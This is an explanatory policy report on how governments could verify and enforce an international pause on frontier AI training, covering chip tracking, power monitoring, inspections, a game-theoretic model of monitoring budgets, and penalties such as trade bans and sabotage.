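Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say these inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Tracking would catch the diversion of new chips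 but miss any that a state had hidden before the agreement began.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a similar problem, tampering with devices at the factory. If inspectors examine one device in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If only 100 are compromised, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Checking a chip's location costs much less than taking it apart, so inspectors could check perhaps one in a hundred, and they would then almost certainly notice if 1,000 were missing.

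It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. One method is for the developer to save copies of its model during training, and for inspectors to rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. This would expose many false records, although a skilled developer might fake records that passed. It would not reveal a training run that the developer had not reported.

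Inspectors could find undeclared work by using sensors to measure how much power the chips used, then checking whether the declared jobs account for all of it. With a 5 per cent margin of error, a data centre of 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000, enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. That error would be tolerable under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because the same 5,000 chips would need more than six years to reach it.

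Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips, so inspectors could compare the traffic with the declared work. They would provide more detail than power readings. But engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced networking hardware to tap every connection, and a tap is useless if the traffic is encrypted and inspectors don't have the key.

Scher and Thiergart like the simpler idea of slowing the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model across many chips means constantly exchanging huge numbers of updates, whereas answering a user mostly means sending text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow links to the outside, and they wouldn't need to see any code. This would obstruct a very large training run, but it wouldn't enforce the MIRI draft's cap, because 128 H100s at full speed could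 reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in three months.

The most precise records would come from the chips. A security feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could keep a signed log of everything the chip did. But existing chips are poorly secured. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's security modules in 2020. A government trying to cheat would have far more resources, and it would have physical possession of the chips.

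Inspectors testing the other side's models have to know that they are testing the model the developer really uses, and neither side wants to show the other its secrets. Confidential Computing may help. One side loads an encrypted model, the other loads encrypted tests, and the chip decrypts them only inside a program that both have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot involved willing partners, so it provides little evidence about whether the chips could withstand a state that wanted to break them. Even if the chips were secure, researchers still don't know how to test for many of the properties that matter.

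Finally, inspectors could interview employees regularly and in private, ask narrow questions about what their employer had declared, and offer protection and money to anyone who reported a breach. Inconsistent answers might also expose a breach that employees were trying to hide. Interviews are almost the only way to check a ban on research, since a new algorithm may leave no physical trace until someone uses it. But they depend on somebody being willing to talk or bad at lying, which would be unlikely in a hand-picked team at a secret military laboratory.

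### How ready are these methods?

A RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues groups the methods for checking compliance into six layers, each of which could eventually be enough largely on its own. Three depend on technology (security features in chips, network taps and physical sensors) and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). The methods that depend on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A determined state could probably get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them. The paper, which had not been peer reviewed, bases these judgments on published research and 18 interviews with experts.

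Scher and Thiergart also think that most of the technical methods need years of development. One exception is a secure processor that could be added to existing chips to monitor them. They think engineers could design and test it in under two years. They are still hopeful about the other methods' absence, because physical access can often replace missing technology. If inspectors can't tell from outside what a data centre is doing, they can go in. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, provided both sides really want it.

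The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative aimed for a higher standard, in which each side proves its compliance without revealing its most important secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) apply this standard to five kinds of agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance*. According to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, their assumptions about technology and politics were deliberately pessimistic. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies, though these tools do not yet exist.

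Secure processors for verifying compliance don't exist yet, partly because of limited funding. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on such processors, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider range of chip-based mechanisms. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with secure chips would cost $120 billion. External sensors would be much cheaper, but precise measurements might require one per chip, or millions in total.

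If the two governments wanted to start checking on each other next year, they could use spies, interviews and foreign inspectors in their data centres, but the methods that would protect their secrets need years of work.

### What makes cheating easier over time

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term problem. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that needs a cluster of 10,000 H100s today will need only 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. Hardware that now fills a site clearly visible in satellite images would then fit in a shipping container. Faster chips would shorten that time further.

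Governments could lower the cap to keep up, but they would then have to watch many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would get more expensive, but neither would suddenly stop working at a particular size.

Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites. Ten buildings with 1,000 chips each could do the work of one with 10,000, and from above each would look like a hospital. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. Chip tracking and whistleblowers could still expose a project split up this way, because it needs the same number of chips and probably more people.

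Chip tracking would become harder if China made its own advanced chips. Washington can now learn a good deal about China's supply because the most advanced chips depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Chinese companies such as Huawei already design their own AI chips, and if Chinese factories could make enough of them, the sales records would be in Chinese hands. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, because it would be too large and complex. But the operators of a known factory could still lie about how many chips it makes. American inspectors would need access to the factory to check, and Beijing would surely ask for the same access to American factories.

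Baker and colleagues conclude that no one can indefinitely prevent people from using a given amount of compute or building AI with a given ability. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while the rest of the world prepares its defences. That is a reasonable goal for a slowdown, but it would probably not be enough for a ban meant to last decades.

### When inspection reveals too much

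A government that meant to comply might still keep inspectors out, even if letting them in could settle most doubts. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help their own side win a war or an arms race.

In their model, one state might secretly build a new weapon while another watches it. Each period of secret work costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success gives the cheat an advantage A over being caught and punished. If the work fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. Keeping the deal is worth up to G more than losing it, and the cheat loses the deal if it either succeeds or is caught. It therefore complies if

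δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλA − k.

The left side is what a state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The faster the secret work or the more decisive the weapon, the higher τ has to be. If satellites and spies can make τ high enough, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspections. Otherwise they need an open one.

Opening up raises τ, but it may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict. A second condition therefore limits how much a state can open up under a deal. The inspecting state's payoff from attacking with what it has learned, plus the other state's payoff from shutting the inspectors out and arming, must not exceed the total the two could share in peace. If deterring cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms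 race.

In talks between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any being built. They couldn't limit air forces in the same way, since a factory making civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers. Inspections might have solved this, but Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

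Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have shown how to reach him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

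Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and other explanations are possible. A government that doesn't want a limit can always object to the inspections, as Evangelista's account of American officials in the 1950s roughly suggests. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it at the lowest cost. In a more recent book, according to New Books Network, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics and argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader can make agreements possible.

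A data centre is hard to hide because it is large and slow to build, but from the outside, the training run in it is hard to tell from ordinary business. AI inspections also put more at risk than most military ones, because an inspector who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model itself, while one who studies a missile factory still has to build a missile.

The location of data centres is less sensitive, although an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. It also helps that private companies own most frontier data centres, which probably contain fewer military secrets than a military base. This would change if either government moved its AI programme onto military bases.

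Coe and Vaynman's model seems too optimistic about AI in one respect. They show that if inspections carried no security risk, two states could always agree to stop arming, however great the temptation to cheat. But they assume that arming is purely a cost. Frontier AI also earns money and speeds up research, so a state that gave it up would lose these benefits even if its rival gave it up too. They mention a similar problem in a footnote: banning all motor vehicles between the world wars would have made armies easier to limit, but it might have harmed civilians too much.

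### Can an inspection reveal only compliance?

An obvious way to protect secrets during inspections is to give the inspectors only a yes or a no. American negotiators did something similar in the 1980s with a sensor that showed only whether a missile was of a banned type. For AI, Baker and colleagues describe small "trusted clusters" of computers on which both sides could run the checks. The inspecting state would supply and guard the computers so that it could trust the result, while the other state would control the room and everything that left it to protect its data.

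Testing a model can reveal very little information to the other side. A thousand yes-or-no answers fit in 125 bytes, while the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, so nobody could steal the model through the answers. But even one answer can reveal a secret. If a Chinese model were tested for skill at cyberattacks, Washington would learn something useful about Chinese cyberweapons from the result.

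Both sides also have to trust the equipment, which could contain a hidden way to spy on the data centre or shut it down. They could design it together, publish the design and take apart random samples. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each side could instead build its own security processor and install both in the device, which would lock if the two disagreed. This might raise the added cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, a small increase if it means neither side has to trust the other's engineers. An outside inspectorate is another option, but only if neither side can infiltrate it, as the CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

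Undeclared data centres are harder to check, because these methods work only on chips that inspectors already know about. If American intelligence suspected a cluster beneath a Chinese army base, someone would have to go inside and would see much else on the base, which is why a cheat would choose this sort of place. Tracking every new chip from the factory would make such visits rarer, because inspectors would know that those chips were somewhere else. Old chips that nobody can trace would still leave some doubt.

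Methods that reveal only whether a site is complying could make inspections of declared data centres much safer, and perhaps acceptable to both governments. But openness would still conflict with security at suspected secret sites.

### Which limits can a government check on its own?

Reciprocity works best for limits that each state can check with its own satellites, spies and purchases, because neither side has to admit the other's inspectors. The table applies this test to the main proposals.

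| Limit | Are a state's own means enough? |
|---|---|
| No new data centres above about 100 MW | Mostly, since hiding one would be difficult |
| No public release of models above an agreed ability | Yes, because anyone can test them |
| A cap on each country's total chips | Partly, while foreign companies supply most of them |
| No training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | Only if large data centres shut down; otherwise inspectors must check their use |
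| No training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | No, because a container of chips is enough |
| Testing and safety standards for unreleased models | No |
| Incident warnings | No, except when someone leaks |
| A ban on research into better algorithms | No, and inspections might not be enough either |

The two governments would have unequal views of each other. Coe and Vaynman argue that open societies are easier to watch from outside. Beijing can read American newspapers, building permits and court filings, while Washington knows more about the supply of foreign chips than about what happens inside China. So Washington would probably want inspections sooner than Beijing, just as it wanted them sooner than Moscow during the Cold War.

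Without inspections, reciprocity could limit how many large data centres the two countries build and which models they release, but it could not reliably limit what they train in the data centres they already have. To do that, each would have to admit the other's inspectors or monitoring equipment, though they could agree to this informally, without a treaty.

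## How much monitoring does a pause need, and how long can it last?

Monitoring costs money and will miss some cheating, so two governments planning a pause have to decide how much monitoring is enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds the least to a side's chance of winning the race. How much it adds depends on how soon the other side finds out and how soon it can respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models both delays and works out how much monitoring a pause needs and in which month the monitoring stops being worth its price.

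This is a working paper by a single author, who prepared the algebra, code and text with the help of AI. The main algebra is short enough to check by hand and is correct, but the simulations are harder to check. The payoffs are assumed, and the technical figures describe one possible scenario.

### One round and a threat to restart

In the model, the leading country proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country first pays for the monitoring, then either pauses or secretly advances. Monitors find a secret advance at an average rate of m per month. If they find it within the response window of w months, the other country can restart its programme, and both end up racing. If they find it too late or not at all, the secret advance succeeds.

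The model has only one round, which Gan calls a review block. A country that cheats can't stop or hide again before the block ends. Because the model includes nothing after the block, the country has no future cooperation to lose, and only the risk that the other side will restart in time deters it. This is still reciprocity, but the retaliation has to come before the country gains from cheating.

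Let q be the chance that monitors find a breakout in time. A country that cheats then gets P with probability q and T otherwise, while a country that complies gets C. Both pay the same for monitoring whatever they do, so that cost drops out. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

C ≥ (1 − q)T + qP,

which rearranges to

q ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3.2 for T, 2.5 for C and 1.0 for P, q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

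The same ratio was the lowest discount factor at which grim trigger sustains cooperation. The threat of a race is weaker in the repeated game because the race lies in the future, and in Gan's game because the cheat might not be caught. With good enough monitoring, a government with no interest in the next round can therefore be as easy to deter as a patient one. But the chance of detection must be much higher than the 5 per cent per period that was enough at a δ of 0.9, because the punishment in Gan's game doesn't go on for ever.

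The 32 per cent figure depends on how much a government values control. If it valued full strategic control ten times as much as survival, rather than four times, Gan's formula would require a 54 per cent chance of detection. At the other extreme, a government in a trust dilemma needs no monitoring to deter it, although its rival may not know that.

### Most breakouts would still succeed

At the 32 per cent threshold, a country that cheated would go undetected 68 per cent of the time. Monitoring this light deters cheating only by making it a bad bet, so it gives little protection against a leader who likes risk, misjudges the odds, or values dominance more than the other side realised.

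In Gan's example, better protection than that would cost more than either country would pay, though a government might reasonably want it. Monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27 times m. Since mutual restraint is worth 2.5 and a race 1.0, neither will pay more than 1.5, which limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. With a 12-month window, that gives a 49 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. A 90 per cent chance would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pact. Gan has no evidence for the 27, so the example shows how a budget limits monitoring but doesn't estimate what monitoring would cost in practice.

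The budget also sets a minimum for the response window. Random findings at rate m have a 1 − e^(−mw) chance of arriving within w months, so the pact deters cheating only if

m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(C − P)]/w,

which is 0.383/w with Gan's payoffs. A shorter window needs more monitoring. When w is 12 months, m has to be about 0.032, which means that monitors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout. When w falls to 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs exactly the 1.5 that each country gains. With any shorter window, at least one of them would rather race than pay.

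Even with enough monitoring at an acceptable price, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as it does in the repeated game.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan bases the follower's response window on how long it would take to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for American regulation. It estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the answers of American models and using American algorithms.

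Copying gets less useful as the gap closes, since there is less left to copy. Suppose that the follower's own research advances it by a each month, that copying closes a share k of the remaining gap G, and that both rates stay constant. The time to catch up is then

(1/k) ln(1 + kG/a).

If about 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from copying at first, a six-month lead takes 12 months to close. In Gan's full simulation, where research speeds up over time, the share is 81 per cent.

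Compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan takes the growth rate from a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), in which compute doubles every six months. If China broke out a year into the pause, it would start from the same models it had on the first day but with four times the compute. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China's own research would run twice as fast, and it would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it broke out two years into the pause, it would catch up in 5.7 months.

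| Month of the pause | Response window | Average time to find a breakout | Cost of monitoring | Value of the pact after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The governments will keep paying for the pact only while it is worth at least 1.0, the value of a race. Its value drops below that at month 18.9, though monitors could still deter cheating after that date.

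This decline would be easy to miss because the gap between the two countries' best models stays the same while the time left to answer a breakout falls by half in two years. In Powell's model of war, by contrast, one side visibly grows stronger. A treaty that only required inspectors to find any breakout within a year would be too slow from the first month.

Other writers noticed the problem in Plan A before Gan published. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) compares the growing stock of chips to firewood piled up in a city. It estimates that compute will grow a hundredfold by 2033, which would make an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about 25 times faster than one before the deal, so a burst that would have taken a year would take two weeks. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded the same month, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo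 agrees that a race after a failed deal could run on ten or even a hundred times as much compute.

If so, the window may shorten sooner than it does in Gan's model. In that model, a tenfold increase in compute makes the follower's own research about three times as fast. Forethought uses an AI Futures Project estimate that the same increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the window would shorten sooner if compute had a stronger effect than Gan assumes.

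### Stopping the clock, or stopping in time

The most direct remedy is to stop building data centres and chip factories as well. If compute didn't grow, a breakout in month 24 would take as long as one in month 1. Forethought leans towards this approach, with AI then improving slowly through better software. But improving AI by adding compute is probably safer, because developers can run large models whose reasoning people can read. Better software also leaks to secret projects much more easily than chips do. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but argues for starting with the hardware limit, because governments could easily lift it later, while demolishing data centres they had already built would be very hard.

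The pause could also be shorter than the 36 months Gan assumes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that it is still unclear which conditions should decide when such limits end, and Gan's figures suggest one. Late in a pause, a breakout can't succeed, because the leader is due to restart before the follower could catch up. In a 36-month pause, this protection begins at month 31.8, which leaves a dangerous stretch of about 13 months from month 18.9. A pause of just under 26 months would have no such stretch, because at month 18.9 less than seven months would remain, too little time for the follower to catch up. This is only a rough guide, since Gan's game puts no value on a head start that falls short of catching up.

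A shorter pause might give up little safety. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent after a 12-month mutual pause, 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing top-expert AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country instead keeps developing its AI, with half as much safety research behind it, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

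The two governments could instead pause earlier, while dangerous AI is still further off. *AI breakout time*, a forum post written quickly before the Trump–Xi summit in September 2026, takes the idea from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. The post proposes a limit that would leave a skilled, well-funded team two to three years from dangerous AI. If researchers found better algorithms, governments would lower the limit, allow each company fewer chips, or destroy the most capable models. The long margin allows for error, since the author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

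Such a limit would make a pact last longer, but still not indefinitely. For two equally strong countries, extending Gan's formula gives a pact that holds for about 31 months if a breakout initially takes two years, and about 46 months if it initially takes three. But a limit that strict might require governments to destroy models that companies already sell, which would make it harder to agree on.

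### What moves the date

Gan reruns the example under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pact can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Top-expert AI is 36 months away at full speed, not 18 | 19.1 |
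| The leader would get 55 per cent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |

The price of monitoring and the growth of compute matter most. Surprisingly, the speed of AI progress hardly matters, but Gan keeps the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time the same in both cases.

A delay of a month or two in restarting is also harmful, and the agreement's own safeguards could cause one. Fitting every chip with a lock against large training runs would make cheating harder, but a country that had secretly learned to break the locks could start at once, while its rival would have to unlock its own chips first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that this could give the first defector more time to build a lead.

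Under a matched safety research term, the follower would do as much safety research as the leader for as long as both complied, and monitors would check that it did. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk that remains after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game's assumed 10 per cent risk raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes a little less tempting, both countries become willing to pay a little more for monitoring, and the shortest workable window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months. The term is worth having even if it makes monitoring up to 27 per cent more expensive. It should also be easier to negotiate than most, since neither side gives up any capability.

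### Rivals of equal strength

The pact is weaker between equals. A follower that relies on its own research rather than copying doesn't slow down as it catches up. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring such a follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the pact could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

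If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a country needs. If it needs a lead equal to 12 months of progress at the full-speed pace when the pause began, the pact can hold until month 12.4. If six months of such progress is enough, the pact can't start.

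This raises a problem for Plan A, under which companies would publish their AI research and other countries would be free to catch up. The plan might make China more willing to sign, and would make secret research harder to hide. But it would also narrow the gap between the two countries, leaving each less time to respond to a breakout. Forethought objects, from the American perspective, that China would be much better placed to win if the deal broke down.

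### Doubtful assumptions

Gan treats a breakout as successful when the follower passes the leader's frozen position. But in Gan's simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader but still loses the race. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. The breakout in month 18.9 therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it for cyberattacks. If all that matters is reaching top-expert AI first, China's cheating is much less of a threat than the main example implies.

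American cheating would then be the greater danger, and the model is weakest there. Gan assumes the window for a breakout by the leader stays at 12 months, even though the leader's compute grows too. If that window starts at 12 months and shrinks in the same way, the pact ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. Beijing would have good reason to use the earlier date.

Gan also assumes that every finding of a breakout is true and that monitors detect breakouts at a steady rate, so they would eventually find any breakout. Neither assumption is safe. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), one test with a fixed false-alarm rate would never flag some disguised training runs, however long it ran. Koopmanschap and Barten can't fully rule out hidden sites, even large ones. If a cheat has a 25 per cent chance of finding a method that no monitor can detect, the monitors have to be better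 at catching everything else, and with Gan's other figures the pact ends at about month 7. If the chance is 50 per cent, the pact can't start. A false finding would set off the race that the pact was meant to prevent, and there would be no later round in which to restore cooperation.

Modeling a single round may understate or overstate the pact's strength. Gan points out that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, since each government would risk losing the other's future restraint. But the game also sets the pact's value at 2.5 at every review, as though the pause were certain to last. If both governments could foresee a collapse in month 19, they would value the pact less in month 12 and might abandon it sooner.

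Gan's most serious omission is the security risk of being inspected. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, which is the same for both countries. At the start of the pause, this uses up 0.86 of each country's gain of 1.5, leaving 0.64. If inspections also did one country more than 0.64 in harm, through lost secrets or military risk, that country would refuse them. Coe and Vaynman argue that this risk has often prevented arms control deals. Leaks that helped the follower copy faster would also shorten its catch-up time, which inspections are supposed to protect. Gan estimates that halving the follower's copying rate would lengthen that time from 12 months to 14.9.

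### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

Everything so far assumes that a country that catches its rival cheating will restart. It will do so only if racing (P) is better than staying paused while the rival pulls ahead (S). In the main example, P is 1.0 and S is 0.6, so restarting is better. But P falls as the race becomes more dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race were above about 53 per cent, instead of the 40 per cent in the example, and nothing else changed, P would be lower than S. A government that discovered a breakout would then do better to stay paused and hope that its rival succeeded safely. The rival would know this, so even perfect monitoring would not deter it.

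The 80 per cent risk in Gan's simulated race is well above that level. When Gan puts the simulation's own risks into the game, the pact becomes possible only after 6.1 months of safety research, when a race has become survivable enough for the threat to be believable. It ends at month 10.4 because the window has shrunk. A much safer technology doesn't solve the problem either. If racing carried a 28 per cent risk, both countries would be willing to restart, but they would gain so little from the pause that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

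The fear that leads two governments to negotiate can also make their threats less believable. Leaders who had said publicly that a race would probably kill everyone would find it hard to convince a rival that they would join one. Plan A's harsher threat is that each country would destroy the other's data centres after a breach. Forethought has nearly the opposite worry about this threat, which is that it is believable only while both governments remain very afraid of superintelligence, and a new president might not be.

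In Gan's model, nothing protects the pact during those first six months. Until a race became survivable, the two governments would need some other way to deter cheating.

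## What could make cheating costly?

In Gan's model, the only penalty for a breakout is that the other country restarts its own programme. That threat fails if the race would be too dangerous to rejoin, or if monitors find the breakout too late, so governments would want other penalties. A useful penalty has to take effect before the cheating country is too far ahead to catch, hurt that country more than cheating helps it, and be one the other country would carry out. If the two countries rely on reciprocity alone, the penalty also has to work without a treaty.

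| Penalty | Fast enough to answer a breakout? | Large enough to deter one? | Would a state carry it out? | Possible without a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting one's own programme | Yes, if the chips are ready | Often | Only if racing is better than falling behind | Yes |
| Stopping chip sales | No | Not alone | Yes | Yes |
| Cutting off rented compute | Yes, but only for rented chips | No | Yes | Yes |
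| Tariffs and trade bans | No | Not if a decisive lead is likely | Yes, at a cost to both | Yes |
| Joint action by other states | Probably not | Not alone | More likely against China than the United States | Yes |
| Security Council sanctions | No | Not alone | No, because of the veto | Yes, under the UN Charter |
| Sabotage | Perhaps | Doubtful, since it may only cause delay | Doubtful, since it could start a war | Yes |
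| Locks built into chips | Yes | Yes, while the locks work | It happens automatically | No |

### Penalties short of force

A government that has kept its chips and staff can restart quickly because it only has to lift its own ban. It can also match its response to the size of the breach. If a Chinese company exceeded a cap once, Washington could allow one American training run of the same size, and both sides could then return to the limit.

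Stopping chip sales is much slower. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, but a cheating state would keep the chips it already has. If all its new chips came from abroad and its compute would otherwise double every six months, an embargo starting on the first day of a breakout would leave it with 11 per cent less compute than planned after one month and 50 per cent less after six. That would hurt a state that cheated slowly, but it wouldn't stop a breakout that needed only the chips already installed.

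An American cloud company could cut off its Chinese customers within minutes. But a state hiding a training run wouldn't use its rival's computers, so the cutoff would mainly hurt ordinary businesses.

Tariffs and trade bans can do more damage, and the threat to use them is believable because both governments have accepted losses of their own in past trade disputes. If a trade penalty harms the cheating country by 0.5 on Gan's scale, on top of the race that follows, the chance of timely detection needed to deter a breakout falls from 32 to 26 per cent.

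Trade penalties deter cheating less when it might bring a decisive lead. In the repeated game, with a δ of 0.9 and a lead worth 10 per period, a state does better by cheating once its chance of getting that lead passes 16 per cent. Even a permanent trade penalty that wiped out everything the state would get from a mutual race would raise this threshold only to 24 per cent. A state that won the lead by cheating could also force the others to drop the penalty.

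Other countries could add to the pressure. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Part III* of their study of hardware-enabled guarantees that no state has a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could therefore delay either country's programme by refusing to sell to it. They might well do this to China if Washington asked. But all three depend on the United States for their security, and it is hard to imagine them cutting off American companies because Washington had broken a deal with Beijing.

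The UN Security Council can order every member state to impose sanctions, but this takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China are both permanent members, and each could veto sanctions against itself, because the UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain only from votes on settling it peacefully. The Council might still be useful against a third country that both wanted to stop.

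### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects rather than wait for it to become dominant. The paper argues that this threat can deter every state from trying to become dominant. It calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without the other destroying it in return.

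Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* sets out the reasoning behind mutual sabotage for a case where the United States is ahead. If superintelligence lets its owner dominate everyone else, China would rather risk war than let the United States get it first, and the United States would rather accept limits on AI than fight China. On this reasoning, both hold back. The threats escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities, so the other side can back down at each step.

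Nuclear deterrence works differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two in a formal model. A nuclear first strike is worth launching only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, I is the cost of trying and D is the damage if it fails. If π is 0.5 and I is 10, raising D from 100 to 200 raises the required prize from 120 to 220. In the paper's AI race, the damage from a catastrophe makes no difference to the decision. No one has a credible second strike, and a state that waits doesn't make the catastrophe any less likely. The second assumption wouldn't hold if waiting led the rival to wait too, which is the purpose of a deal.

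Under MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival won the race. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the threat is pre-emptive, so it doesn't require a state to survive an attack and strike back. The rival also doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, because the risk of losing the project is a deterrent either way.

That loss may not be much of a penalty. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it. With Gan's payoffs, suppose sabotage stops a breakout completely and the other side goes on holding back. The cheat then ends up where it would have been under the deal, minus the resources it spent on racing, and gets 1.9 instead of 2.5. If the other side had restarted instead, the cheat would have got only 1.0. Sabotage alone would therefore have to stop 54 per cent of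 breakouts to deter cheating, whereas monitors have to catch 32 per cent when the penalty is a race.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would also have to spend heavily to protect its project, and would face worse attacks if it carried on. The prospect of worse attacks strengthens the threat, but it relies on damaging more than the forbidden project. The MIRI essay *Refining MAIM*, which doesn't speak for the whole institute, calls this a shift from denial to punishment and argues that it is much more likely to escalate.

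According to the essay, sabotage is also unlikely to do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. But delaying a breakout by three months could still be useful, because it would extend Gan's response window from 12 months to 15 and reduce the monitoring the pact needs by a fifth.

States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against Iran and North Korea. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States, so none of these cases shows that a nuclear power can safely sabotage an equal's programme.

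### Would the threat work?

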